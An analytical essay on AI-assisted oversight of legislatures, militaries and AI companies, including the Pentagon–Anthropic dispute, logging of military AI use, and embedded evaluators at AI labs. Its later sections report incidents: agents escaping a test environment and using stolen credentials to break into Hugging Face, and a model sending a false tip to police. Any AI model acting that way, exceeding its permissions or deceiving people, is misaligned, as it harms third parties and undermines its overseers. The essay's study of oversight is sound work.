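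Smith told the Senate in September 2026 that he had followed the law and that he needed secrecy because Trump had a history of threatening witnesses. His investigation concerned pressure on Congress, so calls to its members were obvious evidence. The day after he testified, Senator Marsha Blackburn sued him for $1 in damages. She alleges that his team obtained a secrecy order without telling the judge that the records belonged to a sitting senator (Walker, 2026, *Jack Smith faces new lawsuit over congressional phone records*).

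There is also a dispute about the content of messages. Deese (2026), in *Jack Smith team reviewed texts involving 44 lawmakers*, reported that Justice Department records indicate Smith's team reviewed texts involving 44 members of Congress, apparently without sending them through a filter team. A filter team is a group of lawyers from outside the case who remove privileged material before investigators see the rest. AI could do that sorting quickly, but it would have to read everything first. If the clause forbids disclosure to the executive, it is unclear whether letting the executive's software read the messages would itself break it.

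The law Congress passed in November 2025 to end a government shutdown required phone companies to notify Senate offices of any legal request for their data, and let senators sue the government for up to $500,000 per violation (The Washington Times, 2025). Senators could sue over violations dating back to 2022, but most of those affected said they would not, according to CBS News' *Most GOP senators whose phone records were searched won't seek damages*. Rupa Bhattacharyya, who handled claims against the government for 12 years, objected that senators could already sue on the same terms as anyone else (Justice Connection's *Senate Provision on Phone Record Data Collection is Pure Grift*).

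On January 22, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 427–0 to repeal senators' right to sue, attaching the repeal to a package of spending bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026). The package became law on February 3, apparently with the repeal still in it, so senators seem to have had the right for less than three months. Under an older statute that remains in force, nobody may bar a phone company from notifying a Senate office, and Blackburn argues that the secrecy order violated it.

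The payments were hard to defend because senators had voted them to themselves for something that had already happened. Requiring notice is more reasonable, since members can't assert a privilege if they don't know someone has their records. But a guilty member who receives notice could destroy evidence. A compromise would make prosecutors tell the judge whose number it is and let a lawyer for the chamber argue the privilege in a closed hearing.

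AI makes call records more revealing, even if nobody listens to the calls. Suppose a president expects to win a vote by 52 to 48. Software detects that three of his supporters, who rarely speak to the opposition's leader, have each called her four times this week. The president now knows whom to threaten or reward before the vote. Similar patterns could suggest how members voted in a secret ballot.

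### Vietnam's delegates online

Publishing what legislators say can make them more cautious, especially if the people who control their careers are reading. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) tested this in the National Assembly of Vietnam, a one-party state, where delegates question government ministers twice a year. About 70 percent of delegates say nothing in these sessions, but the questions can be sharp, and one transport minister resigned after failing to defend his role in a corruption scandal.

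The researchers worked with VietnamNet, a prominent online newspaper, to create web pages for 144 delegates chosen at random from 463. Each page had a scorecard and transcripts of the delegate's speeches and questions, and the researchers updated the pages throughout one session.

On average, the pages had no measurable effect on how delegates performed. But delegates with pages became quieter where more people had internet access. Where about 8 percent of people had internet subscriptions, as in Vietnam's two major cities, delegates with pages asked fewer questions than those without, and their direct criticism of ministers was more than 12 percent lower. Delegates with pages were also 10 percent less likely to win re-election in 2011. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages. The difference arose mostly because the authorities were less likely to renominate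 these delegates and more likely to put them in districts that were hard to win.

Malesky and colleagues argue that authoritarian leaders tolerate criticism in a closed room because they learn from it, but fear it in front of an audience. They describe the internet result as more speculative than the main one. They assigned the pages at random but not the internet connections, and cities differ from the countryside in many other ways. James Anderson disputed their conclusion in a World Bank paper, *Sunshine works*.

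In a democracy, voters can reward a legislator for asking hard questions. Malesky and colleagues cite a pilot analysis from Uganda, which holds competitive elections. Members of parliament covered by the researchers' scorecards there were 50 percent more likely to take part in later sessions. But in many democracies, party leaders decide who may stand for election or how high each candidate appears on the party's list. If those leaders used AI to score every speech for loyalty, their members would have some of the same reasons to stay silent as the Vietnamese delegates.

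### Rosie and the expense claims

Members of Brazil's Congress can claim back the cost of meals, flights, car rentals and fuel, and Congress publishes the amounts and the receipts. Four staff members in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, handled about 1,500 claims a day, according to HackerNoon's *How an artificial intelligence project is helping to make Brazilian politicians more accountable*. In an eight-hour day, that would leave each a little over a minute per claim.

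In 2016 a group of Brazilians raised money online for Operação Serenata de Amor, a project to build a program that would check expense claims by members of the Chamber of Deputies. The program, called Rosie, looked for meals that cost far more than usual, claims from distant cities on the same day, and receipts from companies that were no longer operating. People then checked the suspicious claims. In early 2017 the project sent the Chamber 629 reports about claims by 216 deputies.

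According to Sanders and Schneier's *Rewiring Democracy*, the authorities did not prosecute the deputies and never replied in 80 percent of cases. Rosie began posting suspicious claims on Twitter, where it gained more than 40,000 followers, and some deputies gave money back. *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024) examines the Rosie project and another called Operação Política Supervisionada. Activists in both turned to public shaming only after official bodies had failed to act. They knew that shaming could bring lawsuits and online abuse, but it also won them press coverage and new supporters.

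Rosie measured a real problem, since false claims take public money, but the sums were often small, and a deputy can submit accurate receipts and still sell his vote. Receipts also can't show whether a company did the work, so Operação Política Supervisionada, which began with a salesman's YouTube tutorial in 2013, asked volunteers to visit the companies' addresses and take photographs.

Larger frauds need investigators with legal powers. Brazil's Supreme Court has been examining dozens of legislators' use of the expense allowance since 2021 (Correio Braziliense, 2025). In December 2025, police searched properties linked to two deputies they suspected of diverting money from the allowance, and found 430,000 reais at one deputy's home (Correio Braziliense's *Deputados do PL suspeitos de desvios*, 2025). A judge also gave investigators access to the deputies' bank records, which Rosie never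 had. There is no sign that Rosie prompted either investigation.

Sanders and Schneier found in 2026 that Rosie's code had gone about six years without a substantive update and that the project's public dashboard was offline. If a legislature relies on citizens to check its expenses, the checking may stop when the volunteers move on.

### Tagging politicians who look at their phones

In 2021 the Belgian artist Dries Depoorter built a program called the Flemish Scrollers, which monitored the live video of the Flemish parliament. When it detected a member looking at a phone, it identified them by facial recognition, posted the clip online, and tagged them with a request to stay focused. Two years earlier, the head of the Flemish government had played Angry Birds during a debate.

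The Flemish Scrollers, an art project, used a program to detect whether members of parliament appeared to be looking at their phones. This is a poor measure of attention and an even worse measure of how well a member does the job. A member might be using a phone to play a game, read the bill or ask an aide to check a minister's figures. The program would miss a member who daydreamed without a phone, and might miss one who played a game on a laptop. The project showed how easily a stranger could watch a whole parliament. But if a party counted phone use this way to choose its candidates, it would encourage members to look attentive without giving them much reason to prepare better.

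### The executive, the ethics office and the public

A hypothetical legislator, Dana Reyes, claims expenses for 40 hotel nights in the capital, but her published diary shows her in another city on 15 of them. The program that detects this discrepancy could belong to the president's office, the legislature's ethics office or a newspaper.

The president's office could properly pass the evidence to prosecutors, or an aide could mention it to Reyes the day before a close vote. Even open prosecutions are hard for outsiders to judge. In July 2025, lawyers at Brazil's Chamber counted the inquiries and cases before the Supreme Court and found that 83 percent were against right-wing legislators, according to Correio Braziliense. That could reflect bias, or how many right-wing legislators there are and what they did. People would have more reason to suspect a president's prosecutors, because the court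 is not part of the executive and the president needs Reyes's vote.

An ethics office has less reason to save the evidence for a vote, but it may avoid using it altogether because the legislators who control its budget and rules could be implicated by similar evidence. When the US House of Representatives created an independent ethics office in 2008, for example, it gave the office no power to subpoena evidence. A legislature's majority could also use an ethics office to pursue its opponents while protecting its allies. Britain reduced these problems after its expenses scandal by having a separate body check and publish members' claims.

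A newspaper can publish the evidence the same day, which rules out blackmail. But reporters cannot force the hotel to release its records, and they may prefer to write about an amusing lunch than a dull but expensive contract. They could also be wrong. Reyes might have changed her plans and forgotten to update the diary, and a false accusation may then harm her reputation for years.

It makes sense for both the ethics office and the public to review legislators' expenses. The office can ask Reyes for an explanation before anyone accuses her, and reporters can use published claims to check whether the office is ignoring obvious cases. The executive should need specific evidence and a judge's permission before it searches a legislator's records. Otherwise it could collect minor offenses to use as leverage. Legislators' drafts and private messages should stay closed to routine monitoring for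 the same reasons as judges' drafts.

### Who can see a draft law

A legislature can keep official monitors away from its drafts and still expose the drafts to outsiders by using AI. By the end of 2024, 20 percent of state-level legislative staff in the United States reported using AI, and another 40 percent were considering it, according to Schneier on Security. When an aide pastes a draft amendment into a company-hosted chatbot, the text goes to the company's servers. The contract may forbid the company to keep or read the text, but the aide can't easily check whether it complies. In March 2024, the US House barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant because House data might leak to cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025, the House announced that it would begin giving staff a version of Copilot.

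A record of an aide's conversations with a chatbot could reveal far more than phone records do. It might show which clause a senator would give up, or which objection she cannot answer. Prosecutors could try to subpoena the record from the chatbot's supplier, possibly with an order to keep the subpoena secret. The senator's privilege might then depend, as it did with the phone companies, on whether someone at the supplier noticed whose data it was. The supplier might also have its own interest in the contents, for example if the aide was drafting a bill to regulate AI companies.

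Tools from the executive carry a similar risk. The French government has built an AI model to help parliament consider amendments. A tool like this reveals little if it only handles amendments that members have already filed, because those are public. But if members used it to write amendments and ministers could read the logs, the government would learn the opposition's plans before the debate. A promise to keep the two sides' files apart may not be enough, as Senate staff discovered when they used the CIA's network.

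A supplier can also influence laws without reading any drafts. If many offices ask the same system to write a penalty clause, its usual wording may end up in many bills. Schneier on Security warns that legislators give up some of their own power if they use AI mainly to write down what party leaders or interest groups want.

A legislature could run a model on its own computers and delete the logs on a fixed schedule. This would keep drafts away from companies and ministers, but not necessarily from the legislature's technical staff, who may answer to the majority party. Opposition members would need accounts that the staff could not open. A national parliament can probably find the money and engineers for this more easily than a town council can.

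## Militaries and intelligence agencies

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have a better reason for secrecy than courts or legislatures, because a leak can get people killed. They also have more power to misuse secrecy, since they control most of a state's weapons and can classify the evidence of their own mistakes. The case for shielding them from AI oversight is strong for operations in progress but much weaker for the rest of their work.

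### Why a military might need a shield

Ordinary records often reveal military secrets. Someone who learns that a base has canceled leave, ordered extra fuel and moved blood supplies to a field hospital can guess that an attack is coming without seeing the plan. An AI overseer would collect such records in one place, making it a target for spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, including background checks for security clearances, which are done partly to find out whom a foreign power might blackmail.

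AI oversight could also delay urgent decisions. A warship's crew may have a minute or two to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and they could be killed while waiting for a system to approve their decision. An overseer that steers decisions interferes with the chain of command as well. Each unit answers to one commander so that orders don't conflict and a court can tell who is responsible for a bad one. If a commander orders a crew to fire and the system recommends against it, the crew has to choose which to follow.

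The most serious danger is that an outsider could stop an operation. In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet there with sea drones. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not he was right, a private citizen of another country made a military decision for Ukraine. An AI overseer able to suspend operations would give similar power to its supplier, or to anyone who hacked it.

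These arguments concern people who can watch or interrupt an operation in progress. They apply much less to an inspector who reads the records a year later, and hardly at all to an auditor who checks what the army paid for boots.

### What the law already excludes

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if the user is a private contractor. The Act justifies this exemption on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating warfare. The exemption ends if someone uses the system for another purpose, for example if the police borrow an army's facial recognition software to investigate burglaries.

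The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defense. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. A government that used AI to shut down its parliament could not meet that condition, but it would usually be the first to judge its own compliance.

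Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, notes that most international agreements have such an exception, and argues that governments should be allowed to use it only for national defense, never for wars of aggression. She is concerned that AI makes it possible to monitor whole foreign populations, whom US constitutional law does not protect.

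The AI Act and the convention regulate AI systems, so neither prevents an auditor from using AI to inspect a defense ministry. But their exemptions can make that inspection harder. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but not for exempt military ones, so an inspector may have no logs to examine. The act also classes software that evaluates workers as high-risk. An army could argue that its program for scoring soldiers is exclusively military, and then use it with fewer safeguards than the act requires when an insurance company scores its clerks.

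### Corruption behind the secrecy

Leonard Glenn Francis, a Malaysian contractor known as "Fat Leonard", supplied US Navy ships in Asian ports with services such as tugboats and waste removal. He bribed officers with cash, luxury travel and prostitutes. In return they gave him classified ship schedules and steered ships to ports where he could overcharge. He pleaded guilty in 2015 to a scheme that cost the navy tens of millions of dollars, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024. Prosecutors charged more than thirty people, but a judge later threw out several officers' felony convictions because of misconduct by the prosecution.

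Secrecy did not protect the ship schedules, because people with security clearances sold them. John Beliveau, an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, also passed Francis reports on the inquiry into his company. Beliveau's colleagues eventually planted a false report that they were closing the case, so Francis felt safe enough to travel to San Diego, where they arrested him in 2013.

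AI could have compared his bills with prices for the same services in other ports and checked his invoices, some of which he had forged in the names of port authorities. But the Washington Post reported that navy investigators had already opened more than two dozen inquiries into his company and closed them without charges. More warnings would have helped only if they had reached someone willing to act on them.

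A more recent case involved much less money but a more senior officer. Admiral Robert Burke had been the US Navy's second-highest officer and in 2021 commanded its forces in Europe and Africa. That year he agreed to steer work to a training company in exchange for a job. The company received a $355,000 contract, and Burke retired the following year and joined it on a starting salary of $500,000. A jury convicted him in May 2025, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

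Software looking for unusual prices would probably have missed Burke's contract, which was tiny by Pentagon standards. A program could have found it, without using military secrets, by comparing retired officers' new employers with the contracts they had influenced. It would also have flagged many officers who had honestly taken jobs with suppliers, so investigators would still have had to establish what Burke had agreed to and when.

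The Pentagon's accounts also make theft hard to notice. The department failed each of its first eight annual audits, from 2018 to 2025, because auditors could not find enough evidence to confirm its figures. The failed audits don't prove that anyone stole anything, but the department may not notice missing property if it doesn't know exactly what it owns.

Exempting an entire defense ministry from AI oversight would also exempt a lot of this kind of spending. Instead, government auditors with security clearances could use AI to check contracts, invoices and officers' outside interests without connecting it to live operations. Port bills are harder to handle because they reveal where ships are, but the auditors could receive them after the ships have left.

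### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies that supply a military with AI may also want to limit how it uses their products. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, had supplied American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks targets without human control. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct such warfare safely, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans.

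When the two sides met on February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

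The worry about a veto had some basis. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. No military could comfortably depend on reaching a supplier by phone. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

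But Anthropic had little power to enforce its terms. According to the California court, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once it was in use. The government version of Claude included a tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. The two bans were promises in a contract, and the company would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak. Irion expects that such promises will generally fail to prevent mass surveillance, and that only limits built into the model would be reliable.

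### Two rulings on two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. One of the laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for criticizing it. She doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine because the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a threat.

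On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) points out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that good intentions made no difference. In response to Anthropic's argument that it had no remote "kill switch", the majority noted that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

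The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant to target deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

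Although one court ruled for Anthropic and the other against it, the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The dispute was over how far a government may punish a company for refusing its terms. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude. Lin agreed that the department was free to pick another supplier.

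Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to change suppliers, and perhaps to stop contractors from building Claude into weapons, but a poor reason for Hegseth's announcement, under which a company making army uniforms could not do any business with Anthropic.

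On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lin's ruling had set aside only the designation under the other law.

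Even if Anthropic wins, a supplier's terms will be a weak check on a military that can buy elsewhere. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within days of the break, although it too said its contract would limit surveillance of Americans. A company also has no democratic right to decide how a country fights. Amodei himself said military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies. Congress has a much better claim to set such limits, but as of early 2026 it had not set these two.

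### Soldiers who refuse

A military's own members can also restrain it. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to lift it. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the lawmakers. Kwak did not do so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the command that defends Seoul, testified that he received a similar order from his superior and told reinforcements not to cross a bridge over the Han River. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers.

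The assembly voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the vote happened quickly partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively. Forethought thinks the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

But the refusals were only partial. Soldiers flew to the assembly in helicopters and broke windows to get in, and Kwak, who had sent some of them, later faced criminal charges. Relying on officers' consciences is risky. Officers can also refuse lawful orders, and armies have overthrown more elected governments than they have saved.

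Still, automation could remove a check that sometimes works. Suppose an illegal operation needs ten commanders, each with an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 89 percent. If one AI model controls all ten units and has the same 20 percent chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal falls to 20 percent. Real commanders influence one another, and one refusal may not be enough to stop the operation. But hesitation can spread, and a delay of an hour or two mattered a great deal in Seoul.

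### Training AI to follow the law

An AI system could also refuse illegal orders if its developers trained it to. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. They call an agent that would break the law for its user an "AI henchman", which, unlike a human henchman, would not fear prison. They suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that governments should not use agents in sensitive roles unless they will refuse to break important laws.

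Forethought supports the idea but says researchers still have to work out which laws an agent should follow and how it should decide whether an action is likely to break them. South Korea's constitution illustrates the difficulty. It lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, and an AI system could hardly have determined within minutes whether one existed. But the constitution also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. A system could have recognized that soldiers had no right to stop that vote, whether or not it thought there was an emergency. A short list of clear prohibitions may therefore be more useful in a crisis than a general instruction to obey the law.

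A government that dislikes the refusals could buy a different model or have someone retrain this one. Under the September ruling, it might also be able to treat the refusals as a supply chain risk, because the majority considered the effects of Anthropic's restrictions, not the reasons for them. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring the refusals, so that a supplier who built them in would be meeting a specification instead of imposing its own views.

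Some protections do not depend on an AI system's legal judgment. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorize its use, and restricting where autonomous weapons can operate. It notes that the main US rules on these weapons are in a Pentagon directive that the department could withdraw at any time. Congress could put stronger rules into law through the defense bill it has to pass each year.

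### Who reads the logs

Refusals are more useful if somebody outside the chain of command hears about them. AI systems can record what users asked, what the systems did and some of their reasoning, whereas most officers record less. Forethought proposes logging government AI use and treating the logs as federal records, which would limit officials' freedom to delete them. Automatic alerts would go to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance.

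Forethought argues that companies would be poorly placed to review the logs because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. A committee has a better right to see the logs, but it would need somewhere safe to read them. The CIA's search of Senate investigators' files showed that an agency under review should not host the reviewers' computers. The agency also should not hold the only copy of its logs.

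Keeping logs can also address some of the military's objections. A committee could receive records of most operations after they ended, when a leak would do less damage, and it would have no means of stopping them. An immediate alert would make sense for the few actions that could threaten democracy, such as deploying troops against a legislature, because a later record would come too late to help protect it. Such an alert might, however, reveal a legitimate operation.

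The number of alerts has to be manageable. If military AI systems took a million actions a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the committee would receive 100 false alarms daily. Its staff would soon learn to ignore them. Narrower triggers would reduce the number, but officers who knew the triggers could avoid them. An order given by telephone might also never appear in a log.

Logs could also endanger the people whose refusals matter most. A colonel who receives a dubious order might ask an AI system whether it is legal. If his superiors can search the logs, they can learn of his doubts and replace him before he refuses. Outside reviewers should therefore have access to such questions, but commanders should not be able to search them by name. The military needs some access to investigate leaks and crimes, but that could require a judge's permission, as with a search of a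 legislator's messages.

### OpenAI's help for overseers

Reviewing logs on this scale takes money and expertise that oversight bodies often lack. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it would provide $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products to government bodies that oversee national security. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes plans to test tools that would help reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and actions behind decisions made with AI. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and the findings. OpenAI states that it does not oversee the government and should not do so.

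That division of roles avoids the main objection to Anthropic's position, because officials with a legal mandate would judge the military and a company would only supply the tools. It also suits OpenAI, which won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 and would not want to police such a valuable customer. The $5 million is 2.5 percent of that sum and includes credits, which presumably cost the company less than their face value. Credits also get new users accustomed to OpenAI's products. The help could still be useful to a small inspectorate with no engineers.

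A more serious problem arises if reviewers use OpenAI's models to check decisions the military made with the same models, because both could make the same mistake. OpenAI would also have a commercial reason to prefer that nobody noticed a fault in its product. The company says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible". An oversight body could go further and insist on checking one sample of cases with a rival's model and another by hand. It should also have enough money of its own to keep working if OpenAI withdraws.

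Under OpenAI's plan, findings will go only to authorized government officials. That protects military secrets and keeps the company from interfering, but outsiders cannot tell whether a committee has ignored the findings. The navy's inquiries into Fat Leonard failed in that way for years. An oversight body could at least publish how many serious problems it had found and how many the military had fixed, since neither number would help an enemy much.

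## AI companies

An inspectorate that uses OpenAI's tools to check military decisions has to trust OpenAI's work. A court that uses an AI model to screen judges' shareholdings, or an auditor who uses one to search contracts, also has to trust the model's developer. If the law exempted AI companies from outside oversight, all of these bodies would depend on developers that nobody independent had examined. Exempting a leading AI company would have a wider effect than exempting one court, because it would affect every institution that uses the company's models.

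### Models, staff and executives

Outsiders can oversee three parts of an AI company: its models, its staff and its executives. They can test, for example, whether a model lies to users or tries to get around its monitors. They can check whether engineers, for example, follow the safety rules or copy files they shouldn't. They can also examine the executives, who decide what the company builds, when it releases a model and whose instructions the model puts first.

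Most current oversight effort goes into models. The four outside groups that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 are studying how its models behave or how well the company detects bad behavior. Employees get some scrutiny, mainly from their employer, which can log who opens which file and can usually read messages on work accounts.

Executives get the least oversight. Supervising them is the board's job, but that can be hard. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A law firm later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, but whether or not the board was right, it could not enforce its decision.

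An executive can give a harmful instruction to a model that has passed every test, so better tests of models would not close this gap. Forethought's argument about coups partly concerns this danger.

### Trade secrets, security and state control

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding some information about the company's safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Rivals might also use a leaked training method to build dangerous models sooner, so trade secrets can protect the public as well as the company's profits.

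But companies also claim secrecy for things that don't need it. When a group of authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books, both sides asked to seal so many records that the judge denied every request then pending. The *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) describes "an epidemic of oversealing" and repeats the rule that a party seeking secrecy must justify it with more than vague claims of harm. An overseer could apply the same rule to an AI company's redactions.

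Evaluators can also keep secrets. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see what the model writes. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even with people who know which model it is (METR, 2026).

Each additional person with access to an AI company's systems is another target for spies. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But keeping evaluators out would not make a company secure. In April 2023 OpenAI told its staff and board that an intruder had seen employees' internal discussions. The public learned of the breach from a newspaper more than a year later.

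Companies also have reason to fear what a government might do with inside access. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, officials who could read the company's messages might have looked for employees who opposed their demands. This is a good argument for giving access to someone other than the executive branch. But an independent evaluator usually has no legal power to enter a company, so it needs the company's permission.

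### Incidents that outsiders learned of late

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. From late August, further reports of agents acting outside their instructions came out every week or two, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian article on Anthropic's new evaluators.

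One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic said that this and similar incidents had little impact. Evaluators inside the company could have shortened the time between discovery and disclosure, but they could not have reported the tip before anyone noticed it.

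Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when they see something worrying. Apollo, a lab that tests AI systems for deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

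### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Another argument for a shield is that researchers need to speak candidly. Someone who thinks a safety test is badly designed should be able to tell colleagues without worrying that the remark will appear in a newspaper. The evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests this concern has some basis. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public at the start of October 2026, is a useful case for testing the limits of this argument.

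OpenAI said that an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organization, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). The company called the matter a breach of trust and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It did not explain exactly what the three had done.

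ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

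Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. If OpenAI is right, it enforced a rule that evaluators also need, because few companies would let evaluators in if employees could give them any information they liked. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for cooperating with an investigator it had invited.

On either account, the employees had to fear their employer, not METR. The researchers said the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Keeping evaluators out would not have helped. The candor argument is therefore a weak reason to shield companies from outsiders, and a better reason to limit what a company may do to staff who talk to evaluators. It does support some restraint by evaluators, since researchers might stop writing down tentative worries if outsiders could read every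 internal chat.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) commits the company to protecting staff from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith. Employees can also use an anonymous hotline, and OpenAI recognizes their right to report to government agencies. That right would not obviously cover conversations with METR, which is not a government agency.

Reporting a problem internally can also be risky. AIWI, which advises AI company insiders, cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That share may be so high only because most people complain internally first.

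AI could make it easier to find employees who leak information. After a leak, a company could have software compare the news story with internal documents and list the employees who had opened every document the story drew on. That search might find an engineer who sold a training method to a rival, or one who told a regulator about a hidden accident. If only executives can order the search and see its results, they can choose which of the two to pursue.

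### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The following month, the company announced that it had started giving this access to a team of six from METR. Сизов reports that the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

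Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

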